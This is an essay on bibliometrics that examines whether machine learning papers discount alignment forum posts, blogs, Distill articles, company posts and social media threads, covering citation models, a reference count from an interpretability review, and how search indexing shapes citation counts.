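# How machine learning papers cite alignment forum posts, blogs, Distill articles, company posts and social media threads

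## Informal sources in machine learning and what a credibility discount would be

Machine learning researchers publish most of their formal work in conference proceedings. They usually post it earlier as a preprint, a paper put online before or without peer review, most often on the server arXiv. Their papers also cite informal sources. A paper on how neural networks represent concepts may cite an engineer's blog, an article on an AI company's website, a thread on X, or a post on LessWrong. LessWrong is a discussion forum where many researchers write about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Librarians call most of these informal sources grey literature, meaning work made public outside journals, conference proceedings and commercial book publishing.

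Some people who write for the alignment forums suspect that other researchers distrust a post because of where it appears, and so cite it less than equally good work published elsewhere. This is plausible, but a low citation count isn't enough to prove it, because a post can also go uncited when nobody finds it, when it contains little of use, or when its authors later turn it into a paper. No published study appears to measure the effect of distrust directly. The available evidence consists of related measurements, small counts and a good deal of opinion.

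### Five kinds of source

C. P. Auger used the term "grey literature" at a library conference in 1978 for research reports, a vast body of documents that gave librarians trouble. *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä, 2017) gives two later definitions that are widely used. The Luxembourg definition covers what government, academia, business and industry produce outside the control of commercial publishers, where publishing is not the producer's main activity. The Cochrane handbook, a manual for reviews of medical evidence, counts anything not formally published in sources such as books or journal articles. A strict reading of the Luxembourg definition could exclude forum posts, because a forum exists to publish what its members write, while the Cochrane definition includes them. The Cochrane definition suits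 machine learning better because it depends only on where a text appeared.

"Informal source" is a convenient name for five kinds of text:

- Forum posts: registered users write them on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where other users vote on them and comment underneath.
- Personal technical blogs: a single researcher or engineer runs the site and publishes at will, without an editor.
- Distill articles: the editors of Distill, an online machine learning journal, published them as web pages with interactive figures, after peer review.
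- Company posts: an AI company publishes its staff's writing on its own site, whether as a product announcement or as a research article.
- Social media threads: a researcher writes a chain of short messages on a platform such as X, often to announce a paper.

Unlike the other four source types, Distill is peer reviewed, which makes it formal literature on most definitions. It is included because it shares their web format. If papers cite Distill freely, then the web format alone does not prevent citation, and any reluctance to cite the other four needs another explanation.

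### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009. Its operators describe it as a forum and community for improving human reasoning and decision-making, and AI has become one of its main subjects. The AI Alignment Forum is a narrower sister site under the same management. It replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum and opened on 29 October 2018, according to the *AI Alignment Forum* page on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement.

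The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a database. Every Alignment Forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong, as the team explains in the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. When the team wrote that text in 2021, only 50 to 100 people could post to the Alignment Forum without review. A single text therefore often has two addresses, and an author who cites it can choose which site to name.

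The AI Alignment Forum's team says that journals and conferences might once have been the best tools for the job, but that a forum now offers immediate publication, ratings from many readers, and easy linking. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) adds the aim of making it easier for newcomers to start technical alignment research. Some users go much further. In the comments under *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post, a writer who had moved there from neuroscience called waiting for peer review, instead of getting it in the comments, "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". That is one enthusiast's opinion, but it does explain why someone who could post to arXiv for free might choose the forum.

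Researchers post other work on forums because it doesn't suit a paper. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, posted research notes that they did not consider a good fit for a paper but thought the community might use. They had tested sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can read, to see whether these features could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activity, did better and used fewer resources, and the team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders as a result. Anyone who works on sparse autoencoders has good reason to cite this result, and has to cite a forum post to do so.

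MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) wrote in *An alignment journal* that preprint servers and online forums avoid the delays of established venues but generally offer less quality certification and institutional legitimacy. They are the managing editors of a planned peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, so they have a stake in this claim.

The AI Alignment Forum's threshold for posting also matters for any comparison. Its FAQ offers the rule of thumb that a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab is a welcome contribution. Results from a leading laboratory therefore appear alongside half-formed ideas, and one would expect the average post to attract few citations, even from readers who trust the site completely.

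### A ranking of grey literature

If researchers widely agreed that forums deserve less trust than blogs, one would expect the agreement to turn up in written guidance on using grey literature. The guidelines by Garousi and colleagues are for software engineers who write systematic reviews, which is a neighbouring field and not the same one. They adapt a model from management research that has two dimensions. Expertise is the extent to which a reader can determine the producer's authority and knowledge. Outlet control is the extent to which explicit, open criteria govern how people write, moderate or edit the content. Together these give three tiers:

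1. High control and high credibility: books, magazines, theses, government reports and white papers.
2. Moderate control and credibility: annual reports, news articles, presentations, videos, wiki articles, and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions.
3. Low control and credibility: blog posts, emails and tweets.

Discussion forums are missing from the list. The closest category is question-and-answer sites, which Garousi and colleagues added to the model themselves and ranked above blogs. Forum posts could rank above blogs or level with them, depending on how forums are classified. They would go in the middle tier if LessWrong's votes and moderators make it similar to Stack Overflow, and in the bottom tier with personal blogs if a forum post is treated as a blog post on a shared site.

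The tier also counts for less than the labels suggest. It is one of 20 checklist items, each worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and most of the others concern matters such as the author's expertise, the method and the balance of the argument. Garousi and colleagues tried the checklist on five sources about software test automation. A blog post scored 13 out of 20 and a bachelor's thesis scored 12, although the thesis got the full point for its outlet and the blog post got none. Both would pass the threshold of 10 that they offer as an example. The tiers are also not clearly separated. A presentation moves to the bottom tier if it only suggests new ideas, but the worked example puts presentations there from the start. Five sources are too few to test the scheme, which is advice to reviewers and includes no data on what machine learning authors do.

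### From a text to a counted citation

A credibility discount is the part of a source's lower chance of being cited that comes from readers trusting its venue less, with content, author and visibility held equal. To see how much of a gap that could explain, it helps to write out the steps between a text and an entry in a citation index, which is a database such as Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar that records which works cite which. Take one informal source and one new paper on a related subject. The chance that the index ends up with a citation from the paper to the source is

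P(recorded citation) = P(found) × P(useful once found) × P(cited in this form once used) × P(recorded once cited)

Each factor is conditional on the step before it, so the product is exact as long as nobody cites a text without finding and using it. P(found) depends on search engines and on whom the authors follow. P(useful once found) depends mostly on what the text contains. P(cited in this form once used) is the chance that authors who used the text cite this version rather than another version or nothing. P(recorded once cited) depends on whether the index recognises the entry in the reference list.

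Distrust mainly lowers P(cited in this form once used). Researchers who relied on a post hesitate to cite it directly, perhaps because they expect a reviewer to object. Distrust will also have some effect on the earlier steps, since a researcher who thinks poorly of a site may never open the link.

The same factor also falls, for a reason unrelated to trust, when a preprint or conference paper reports the same work. Work on sparse autoencoders again provides an example. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, also compared sparse autoencoders with simpler probes and reached a discouraging conclusion. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this paper and the DeepMind notes. But this project appeared as an early post, the paper, a Twitter thread and a further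 post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, in which the researchers reported that their results had become substantially more negative since the early post. Anyone who now cites the paper instead of the early post is citing better evidence, so the early post loses a citation even though no one distrusted it.

The two bodies of work address nearly the same question and share some authors. The forum post is the source to cite for the DeepMind notes, while the other project's post mostly points readers to its paper.

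The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the factors combine.

| Step | Forum post | Blog post | Blog ÷ forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(found) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| P(useful once found) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| P(cited in this form once used) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| P(recorded once cited) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| P(recorded citation) | 0.015 | 0.108 | 7.2 |

Suppose researchers write 1,000 new papers on a subject that a forum post and a blog post both cover. They find the forum post while writing 200 of the papers, use it in 100 and cite it in 30, and a citation index records 15 of those citations. For the blog post, the same steps give 400, 200, 120 and 108. The index therefore shows 7.2 times as many citations for the blog post, although the two texts are equally useful once found. Most of the gap comes from search and record-keeping. Distrust of the forum can account for at most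 a factor of 2, the difference in how often researchers cite each text after using it. Someone who saw only the index counts may well conclude that researchers look down on the forum. Counting citations by hand in the 1,000 reference lists would remove the index's errors, but the ratio would still be 120 to 30, or 4, which is at least twice the discount.

Even the factor of 2 may disappear once paper versions are taken into account. Suppose that half of the forum posts that authors use have a paper version, that authors always cite the paper when there is one, and that none of the blog posts have one. Then the rate of 0.3 for forum posts is an average of zero for the half with papers and 0.6 for the half without. In that case, authors cite forum posts without a paper version at the same rate as blog posts, so there is no discount.

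The ceiling of 2 rests on the assumptions that distrust doesn't affect the earlier steps and that blog posts have paper versions no more often than forum posts do. If a quarter of the blog posts had papers that authors cited instead, and no forum posts did, the citation rate for the remaining blog posts would be 0.8, and the factor left for distrust would rise to about 2.7. Estimating a discount from real citations therefore requires checking, source by source, which texts have a paper version.

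### Three claims

Someone who complains that researchers don't take forum posts seriously may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence:

1. Authors discount informal sources against papers.
2. Authors discount forums against other informal sources.
3. Authors discount alignment forums against other forums.

The claim about papers is the easiest to believe and the least specific to forums. One could test it by comparing how authors treat the same work as a web page and as a preprint. Peer review can't fully explain a preference for papers, because machine learning authors routinely cite unreviewed preprints. The fuller plan for the alignment journal, also titled *An alignment journal*, groups preprints, technical reports and the Alignment Forum together as informally reviewed work, which is very fast but gets feedback that is uneven and hard for outsiders to read. If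 authors still prefer the preprint to the post, the cause must be something other than peer review, such as the preprint's appearance, its permanence, how easy it is to cite, or habit.

Publishing on a forum is a handicap in itself only if forum posts fare worse than other informal sources. A fair test of whether they do would compare similar content by the same author on a personal blog and on LessWrong. Comparing the average forum post with a famous blog would be unfair because the Alignment Forum sets a low bar for the contributions it welcomes. The three-tier ranking does not support the claim that forum posts fare worse.

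A discount specific to alignment forums would come from their reputation rather than their format. The comparison would be with a technical post on a site like Stack Overflow, which also has votes and comments but isn't associated with a movement worried about AI catastrophe. Whether there is a discount probably depends on who is citing. An alignment researcher who knows how few people can post to the Alignment Forum without review might trust an unfamiliar name more there than on a private blog, which would make the discount a premium.

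## How often each kind of source is cited

A credibility discount would be measurable only if machine learning papers cited informal sources fairly often. *More Than Just Black and White* (Sesagiri Raamkumar, Foo and Pang, 2015) analysed the references of 122,406 articles from the ACM Digital Library, the archive of a large society for computing research. About 16% of the references were to grey literature. The share was highest, at 17.61%, in conference proceedings, where most machine learning papers appear. This doesn't show that about one in six machine learning references goes to something like a blog or a forum post, because the figure probably includes other kinds of source and the articles date from 2015 or earlier.

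### What the 16% contains

The abstract of the ACM study gives the share without defining grey literature. Librarians have traditionally used the term for conference proceedings, reports and doctoral theses, and researchers seem to use it similarly. *How scientific papers mention grey literature* (Schöpfel and Prost, 2020) examined 1,606 papers from 2018 that mention the term, and analysed the content of a random 70 of them. The papers usually used it for reports and conference papers. Most of them came from medicine and related subjects, so they are only weak evidence of how a computer science study would use the term. The ACM study probably didn't count ordinary conference papers as grey, since computer scientists cite so many of them that the share would have been far above 16%. It more likely counted technical reports, theses and manuals.

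The articles are also older than the study. *A Framework for Scientific Paper Retrieval and Recommender Systems* (Sesagiri Raamkumar, Foo and Pang, 2016), a later technical report, describes a prototype tool for finding papers, built on an extract from the ACM library covering 1951 to 2011. The tool used the 103,739 articles in the extract that had full text and metadata, and a search experiment in the 2015 study used exactly the same number. So the 16% almost certainly describes papers from 2011 or earlier. In 2011 LessWrong was two years old and neither Distill nor the Alignment Forum existed, so hardly any of the grey references can have been to the sources compared here.

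The search experiment is more relevant than the percentage. The team wanted search systems to promote grey literature, so it tested ways of boosting it in the rankings for 10 research topics. Grey items consistently rose to the top of the results, and more of them appeared in the first 20. A ranking formula can therefore largely determine whether a researcher sees such a source, which is the first step towards a citation. The experiment did not test whether researchers cite the sources a search engine shows them.

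### Web addresses and tweets

Other studies have counted the web addresses in papers. *Persistent URIs Must Be Used To Be Persistent* (2016) covers more than 1.8 million papers from 1997 to 2012, taken from arXiv, journals published by Elsevier, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Their text, footnotes, tables and reference lists contained almost 4 million web addresses, or a little over two per paper. Because some of these were links to scholarly papers, the researchers separated those from links to what they called the "web-at-large", which still mixes blogs with software, databases and company home pages.

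*The Rise of Open Science* (2023) covers a later period and subjects closer to machine learning. Its sample is 1,062,586 arXiv papers in computer science, physics and mathematics from 2011 to 2021. Only 199,102 papers, or 18.7%, mentioned any web address that the study counted. Of the 598,577 mentions, 39.8% were links to methods, 19.9% to data and 40.3% were supplementary. Blogs and forum posts have no category of their own and would probably count as supplementary, along with many other kinds of link. If so, they appeared in at most a small minority of papers. But physics and mathematics may lower the share, and the data end in 2021, before much of the forum work that interpretability papers now cite was published.

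Tweets are easier to isolate because their addresses have a fixed form. *Which papers cited which tweets?* (2020) reports a search of the reference lists in Scopus, a citation index that covers all academic fields. Between 2007 and 2019, 2,909 papers cited 5,506 tweets, out of more than 35 million papers published, or about one paper in 12,000. Machine learning researchers use X heavily and may well cite tweets more often, but even at a hundred times this rate, fewer than one paper in 100 would cite a tweet. The search would also miss tweets cited without their addresses. It can't detect the most common use of a thread either, which is when a researcher learns of a paper from the thread and then cites the paper.

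None of these studies reports how often machine learning papers cite blogs or forums, so getting a rough idea requires reading the papers' reference lists.

### One reference list, counted by printed address

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is a long review of unsolved problems in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers from what happens inside it. It is a favourable case for the forums, because many people in this subfield post on them. The count below takes the first 352 entries of its reference list, which run alphabetically from the start to Seshia, and sorts them by the address they print:

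- An entry with a LessWrong or Alignment Forum address is a forum post, even if the entry names the other forum.
- An entry on a site that an AI company runs is a company post, whether it holds research, policy or product documentation.
- An entry that names Distill as its journal is a Distill article.
- An entry on a researcher's own site is a personal blog post, unless it is a copy of a published paper.

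The last two columns count repeated entries as one text and show how many of the texts have an author who also worked on the review.

| Kind of source | Entries | Share of 352 | Different texts | Texts by the review's own authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 28 | 8.0% | 27 | 18 |
| Company posts | 18 | 5.1% | 18 | 6 |
| Distill articles | 9 | 2.6% | 8 | 0 |
| Personal blogs | 1 | 0.3% | 1 | 1 |
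| Social media threads | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All five kinds | 56 | 15.9% | 54 | 25 |

Two more entries point to the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The blog fits none of the five kinds of source. The remaining 294 entries are mostly conference papers, journal articles and preprints.

The shares in the table illustrate one paper's reference list and are not an estimate for the field. Even the length of that list is unusual. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), the average paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had 55.2 references in 2024. With the same shares, a paper with that many references would cite about four forum posts. That must be far too high as an average for machine learning as a whole, since most of the field works on subjects that the alignment forums rarely discuss.

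Still, the review cites more forum posts than company posts or Distill articles, so researchers in this subfield don't exclude a source just because it was posted on a forum. A reference list can't show how many posts they used without citing.

The 15.9% figure is close to the ACM study's 16% only by coincidence, because the two count different things. The share depends heavily on the definition used. Excluding the peer-reviewed Distill articles and including EleutherAI's blog puts informal entries at about 14% of the list. Roughly 90 other entries give an arXiv address but name no journal or conference. If those also count as grey literature because they haven't been formally published, the share rises to about 40%.

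Counting every citation with an arXiv address as unreviewed work would be an overcount, because authors often print the arXiv address of a paper that has been through review. The list does this for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and appeared at NeurIPS in 2020. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that about 80% of the indexed papers from three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, also have an arXiv identifier for the years 2022 to 2024.

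### Who wrote the cited posts

Two thirds of the forum posts in the list are self-citations in the broad sense that at least one of the review's many authors also wrote the post. Neel Nanda, for example, co-wrote both the review and several of the posts. Excluding all texts by the review's own authors leaves 9 forum posts, 12 company posts and 8 Distill articles, so forum posts are no longer the most common kind of source.

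Researchers who cite their own post know how they ran the experiment, so they don't need to rely on the forum's reputation to judge whether the work is sound. The 18 self-cited posts are therefore little evidence of how a stranger would judge a forum post, though they do suggest that the authors didn't expect readers to object to one. The 9 others are better evidence, and they include posts by people with an established name in the field, such as Paul Christiano, as well as one by a writer known only as nostalgebraist. The Distill articles all come from people outside the author list.

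Self-citation is acceptable here because the review has dozens of authors, many of whom work on the problems it describes, and a thorough survey of a small subfield will inevitably cite them. The same pattern would be more suspicious in a short paper by two people. But a count of forum citations that doesn't separate self-citations from citations of other people's work will make the forums look more widely accepted than they are.

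Of the 27 forum posts, 14 are from 2024 or January 2025, the month the review appeared, while the Distill articles are from 2017 to 2020. The review mostly uses the forums for recent and often unfinished work, and Distill for older results that the subfield already treats as standard. For example, it cites the early forum post by Kantamneni and colleagues because the paper that replaced it wasn't out yet.

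### What counts as a company post

The company row depends on the coding rule. Ten of its 18 entries lead to Transformer Circuits, a site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its research. Another is the PDF that OpenAI released on its own site to introduce GPT-2. Three aren't research: Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies for managing dangerous capabilities, and a page of Anthropic's documentation on how to write instructions for its Claude models. Counting only research articles and posts, and treating the GPT-2 PDF as a paper, would cut the row from 18 entries to 14.

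Classifying sources by web address also puts some company research in the forum row. Two of the forum posts come from Google DeepMind's interpretability team and would move to the company row if the classification went by employer. The right choice depends on the question. Someone studying distrust of forums has to classify by address, because a sceptical reader would react to the address.

Authors may cite a company's site for reasons unrelated to the quality of its research. A company's policy document, for example, is the only authoritative source for what the policy says. Broader reports on AI contain many claims of this sort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, has more than 1,400 numbered references, and its section on societal resilience includes the OpenAI Foundation's pledge of $25 billion and Anthropic's announcement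 of $10 million for research on AI's economic impact. The natural source for either fact is the announcement itself. Forum posts are seldom the official record of anything. A high count for company posts can therefore reflect the need to document what companies do, and comparing it with the forum count would not show which research readers trust more.

### Posts, papers and the denominator

A reference list contains only texts that somebody cited, so it can't show on its own whether forum posts are cited at a low rate. Calculating that rate also requires the number of forum posts that papers could have cited. This number is large, and most of the posts it includes were not written as research.

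Let r be the share of a forum's posts that report research, c the average number of citations to a research post, and d the average for all other posts. Then the average for the whole forum is

citations per post = r × c + (1 − r) × d

Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, of which 100 report research, and that papers cite each research post 5 times and the others never. The forum averages 0.5 citations per post. A journal that publishes 100 papers, each also cited 5 times, averages 5 citations per paper. The forum's average is ten times lower, although its research is cited just as often. These numbers are invented, but a forum that invites half-formed ideas is bound to have a small share of posts that report research.

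The best available figures on the real mixture come from a dataset of alignment writing. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected texts from forums, arXiv, blogs, newsletters, books and interview transcripts. These are the parts that matter for the comparison:

| Source | Texts in the 2022 dataset |
|---|---|
| LessWrong posts | 28,252 |
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
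| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers on alignment, collected by hand | 707 |
| Reports available only as PDFs | 323 |
| Distill articles | 49 |

For every arXiv paper on alignment, there were about three Alignment Forum posts and 40 LessWrong posts. Kirchner and colleagues treated the Alignment Forum posts as alignment research, but used the LessWrong posts as a baseline, along with papers on unrelated subjects such as quantum physics. If every citation went to an Alignment Forum post, dividing the citations by the number of LessWrong posts would give an average 13 times lower than dividing by the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts.

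The ratio of three posts to one paper is uncertain. The number of alignment papers in the team's collection fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising, so the team suspected that they had missed recent papers. They trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite, ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section, and kept everything that scored above 75%. The dataset lists 4,621 papers from this search. If all of these count as alignment research, there were up to 5,328 papers and 2,138 posts, or about 2.5 papers per post.

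Neither version is very reliable. The hand-made collection was incomplete, and the classifier was only moderately accurate. Given a random alignment paper and a random paper from the other group, it would score the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. The same dataset can be used to support either the claim that alignment researchers mostly publish on forums or the claim that they mostly publish papers.

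Posts and papers also differ in size. Most researchers in the dataset had written fewer than five articles, but a few had written more than 60. Stuart Armstrong had 154 in the part of the dataset on the theoretical foundations of alignment, which people mostly discuss on the forum. Someone who develops an idea over ten short posts adds ten to the denominator, while a paper on the same idea would add one. Other researchers will probably cite only one or two of the ten posts, even if they take the idea as seriously as they would in a paper.

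### Why the subject has to match

The share of a source's posts that get cited can be a very misleading measure, as combining the 2022 dataset with the interpretability review shows. The dataset has 49 Distill articles, and the review cites 8 of them, or about one in six. The dataset also has 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, but only one of the review's forum citations is old enough to be among them. It is nostalgebraist's August 2020 post on the logit lens, a way of reading a language model's provisional predictions from its intermediate layers. On these figures, a Distill article was about 350 times as likely to be cited in the review as an Alignment Forum post from the same years.

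Subject matter is a likelier explanation for the factor of 350 than distrust, which could not plausibly produce so large a difference. Distill published several of the articles that started mechanistic interpretability, including those on feature visualisation and circuits, while the Alignment Forum mostly covered other topics. Kirchner and colleagues sorted their texts into five groups by content and found that theoretical work, on the foundations of alignment, human values and AI governance, tended to appear on the forum, while applied work tended to appear on arXiv. A reviewer of interpretability research had little reason to cite even a good argument about governance.

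The other 26 forum posts that the review cites all came out after the dataset. This partly reflects the usual preference for recent work. More interpretability researchers also began posting on the forums, and their colleagues cited them. If a fixed distrust of the forums were the main reason for the earlier neglect, it should have reduced citations of the later posts too. The forums' reputation may have improved, but then the older posts would probably have benefited at least a little as well.

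A usable denominator would therefore include only posts that report research on the citing paper's subject, and the resulting citation rate would be compared with the rates for blog posts and papers on that subject from the same years. A classifier like the one in the 2022 study could do some of the sorting, because it uses only a text's title and abstract, regardless of where the text appeared. But it sorts by subject and not by quality, so someone would still have to read the posts to separate careful experiments from speculative questions on the same topic.

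## Identifiers, search indexes and lasting links

Even among posts and papers matched by subject, citation counts depend on whether Google Scholar or another index has a record of each source. Journals routinely supply these records. For a web text, the writer or the site's operator has to supply them, and often neither does.

A recorded citation needs four things to go right:

1. The web page states its title, author and date in a form that software can read.
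2. The index accepts the page.
3. An author who cites the text writes a reference with the same details, usually by copying a BibTeX entry, the structured record from which most machine learning papers build their reference lists.
4. The index matches that reference to its record of the page.

### How Google Scholar reads a web page

Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* describe the first two steps. A page should have tags, which are hidden lines in its HTML code, for the title, the authors and the publication date. If any of the three is missing, Google Scholar ignores the tags and guesses from the layout. It takes the largest text at the top as the title and slightly smaller text next to it as the authors. If a page prints the site's name in larger letters than the title, Google Scholar may record the site's name as the title. Because it often treats documents with the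 same title as duplicates, it can then drop many of the site's articles from the index.

The rules on content are a bigger obstacle. A site must consist primarily of scholarly articles, such as papers, technical reports, dissertations and drafts of these. Visitors must be able to read the full text or the whole abstract without signing in, clicking or scrolling. LessWrong would fail on a strict reading because most of its posts aren't research, while the Alignment Forum has a stronger case. A company site that mixes research with product news may not qualify, and a social media platform clearly doesn't. But these are instructions to webmasters, and the forums' experience shows that the software applies them less strictly.

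An author can also avoid the problem by uploading a PDF to a personal site, with the title in large type, the authors underneath and a bibliography at the end. According to Google Scholar, its robots should find such a file within several weeks.

Software also matches references automatically, and nobody enters or corrects them by hand. It looks for a section with a heading such as "References" and expects formal citations in a common format, so a machine learning paper that links to a blog only in a footnote will probably add nothing to the blog's citation count. Errors in a text's record also reduce its count, because correct references to the text no longer match the record. Corrections usually take six to nine months to appear after the site fixes its tags, and may take several years for a very large site.

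A DOI, the permanent registered identifier that journals give their articles, isn't among the three required details. A blog post can get into Google Scholar without one. A DOI mainly adds a lasting address, since the publisher can redirect it when the article moves.

### The BibTeX entry

Authors rarely type the reference for a published paper, because the publisher or preprint server offers an entry to copy. When a web page offers none, citing authors have to write their own, and these will differ. One author may give the writer's username and call the site LessWrong, while another gives the real name and calls it the Alignment Forum. If 12 papers cite a post, seven in one form and five in the other, a search index that doesn't match the two forms will show two records, with seven and five citations, instead of one record with 12.

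Some company research posts avoid this. The sample entry in the documentation for nuartz, software for displaying Markdown text, is for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 research post by Anthropic. The entry has the type "article", names the lead authors and gives Anthropic's own site, "Transformer Circuits Thread", as the journal. Nothing in it is false, but an author who copies it gets a reference that looks just like one to a journal article, and a reader who doesn't know the site could easily take it for a journal.

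The table shows the usual situation for each kind of source. Individual sites differ, especially blogs.

| Kind of source | DOI | Ready-made BibTeX entry | Google Scholar tags | Author's real name | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | No | Missing when users asked for one | Up to the forum's developers | Often a username | Often two, one on each forum |
| Personal blog | Rarely | If the owner prints one | If the owner adds them | Usually | Depends on the owner keeping the site |
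| Distill article | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanent through the DOI |
| Company post | Rarely | On some research posts | Varies | On most research posts, less often on announcements | The company can move or remove it |
| Social media thread | No | No | No | Display name or handle | The writer can delete it |

Google Scholar should treat the LessWrong and Alignment Forum copies of a post as one work, even though they have different addresses, because their text is the same. It groups versions of a work together, according to its *Publisher Support* page. *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar*, a guide for people who run academic websites, adds that this works across domains as long as the content is very similar.

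Distill and the forums are at opposite ends of the table mainly because Distill's editors built their site as a journal, while the forums' developers built theirs for discussion. The difference has little to do with what the texts contain, and a forum could remove much of it with a small amount of code.

### The forums' requests for citation support

LessWrong users have discussed these tags several times. In one early discussion, they considered whether the site could become credible enough for other institutions to cite, and whether Google Scholar would accept it. Gwern Branwen, who runs gwern.net, argued that Google Scholar is automated and can't be as selective as Wikipedia's editors. LessWrong already stored each post's title and username, so it could generate the tags automatically. Branwen had just added tags to his own site and was waiting to see if they would work. Another user reported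 that Google Scholar had already indexed the Alignment Forum copy of at least one of his posts, though it listed no citations.

In 2023 a user asked for built-in citation support and pointed to MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, which already offered it. Neel Nanda replied that generating a BibTeX entry would be easy, but that it would be much less useful unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts, and he had no idea how to arrange that.

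Branwen replied that a few tags were enough, because they had got gwern.net into Google Scholar. He had copied them from the websites of Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer whose pages he knew were indexed. The set included tags for the title, author, date and address of the full text, and several meant for social media. He wasn't sure which were necessary. Even with the tags, he still checks the search results for his name by hand and occasionally merges records when Google Scholar has split one of his texts into several works. A forum with tens of thousands of posts can't rely on each writer to do that.

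His account is good evidence that a site without a DOI or a publisher can get into a search index, but it can't show that the tags were the cause, because gwern.net is well known and papers were citing it anyway.

A user later asked for a BibTeX tool alone. He thought the lack of one explained a non-trivial part of why reports written for policymakers ignore research on the forums, although he also thought most AI posts there weren't fit to be cited. A site developer replied that adding a BibTeX entry to each post's menu seemed reasonable, along with a PDF export, and offered to review and accept the code if someone wrote it. This offer doesn't establish that LessWrong ever got the tool.

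Such a tool may change less than people expect. Typing a BibTeX entry takes a minute or two, and a researcher who needs a result will spend that time. A missing BibTeX entry matters more for marginal citations, such as the fifth example in a list of related work, where an author may choose whichever source is easiest to cite. Being indexed may not bring citations either. One LessWrong user put work on PhilPapers, a philosophy index that feeds into Google Scholar, and found that this made it more visible but didn't get it cited, though that is only one person's experience.

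### EA Forum posts in Google Scholar

Forum posts can end up in search indexes without any planning. In 2022, EA Forum users noticed that some of the forum's posts were appearing in Google Scholar, some under the wrong titles. One post was the top result for "effective altruism", and nobody could see why.

Users suggested two explanations, both of which may be right. One was that Google Scholar had classified some posts as scholarly and, finding no tags, had inferred the titles from the page's code. The other was that Google Scholar had found the posts through academic papers that cited them. If the second is right, posts already cited in papers would be the most likely to show up in a search, which would widen the gap between well-known posts and the rest.

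A search restricted to the forum's address gave about 48 results. This number is a poor guide to how many posts were indexed because Google Scholar, by its own account, estimates such totals from a small fraction of the index. The search also covers only the primary version of each work, so the same search on LessWrong's address could miss posts that Google Scholar had filed under the Alignment Forum. Searching for several dozen titles one by one, as Google Scholar recommends, would give a much better estimate.

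A developer of the EA Forum had code ready to add the tags to every post, but worried that Google might treat this as spam, since most of the forum's content isn't academic. A user who worked in search engine optimisation was more than 90% confident that Google would ignore the unsuitable posts, though he had no source. The developer was willing to go ahead on his advice.

### Usernames in place of names

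Better tags don't help if the author field contains a username. Google Scholar asks for the full name of at least the first author, but its software can only record what the page provides. The EA Forum's adviser expected Google Scholar to store usernames unchanged. The same problem came up in the LessWrong discussion, where one participant called it awkward and hard to solve.

BibTeX can also misformat pseudonyms, because it parses the author field as a personal name and normally treats the last word as the surname. A hypothetical user called Red Kettle would appear in many reference lists as "R. Kettle". If another author knows Kettle's real name and cites the same post under it, the two references will share a title but not an author, and a program that matches on both may not connect them. Even if it does, the citation may never reach the profile that lists the writer's published papers.

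Another LessWrong user suggested telling writers that they are more likely to be cited if their username is their real name. This is probably true, both because a real name makes the reference easier to record and because it lets the reader see who wrote the post. An experiment that found more citations for real names would have to separate these two effects before anyone could draw conclusions about trust from it.

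### Links that stop working

A reference to a web page is useful only while the page exists. The best figures on this come from software engineering, a neighbouring field. In *Grey Literature in Software Engineering*, Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2021) examined 446 reviews of software engineering research from 2011 to 2018, of which 126 cited grey literature. They tried to find each of the 1,246 grey references. Of these, 51.5% were still available, 24.8% gave no address, and 23.7% had a problem with access.

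The abstract reports that 49% of the addresses no longer work, but this figure seems to include references that never gave an address. Among references that did give one, a little under a third had access problems. The other failures occurred because the citing authors left out the address, so website owners could not have prevented them.

The rate for machine learning could be higher or lower. The software engineering references included many kinds of document from consultants and companies, and a company that reorganises its website can break hundreds of links at once. A forum has one operator who can keep every post's address working, so a link to a forum post may well last longer than a link to a personal blog, which disappears when its owner stops paying for it. In a social media thread, the writer can also delete a single message from the middle and leave the rest making little sense.

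Google Scholar periodically revisits the pages it indexes and may drop articles that its robots can't fetch. If a post goes offline, an author who wants to cite it later may find neither the page nor a Google Scholar record of it.

### Checks for invented references

Missing index records became a more serious problem in 2026, when conferences and preprint servers began to penalise papers that cite nonexistent works. Language models often produce such references when authors ask them for sources. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference at three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. A program that searches only academic databases can mistake a real but unindexed blog post for a nonexistent work.

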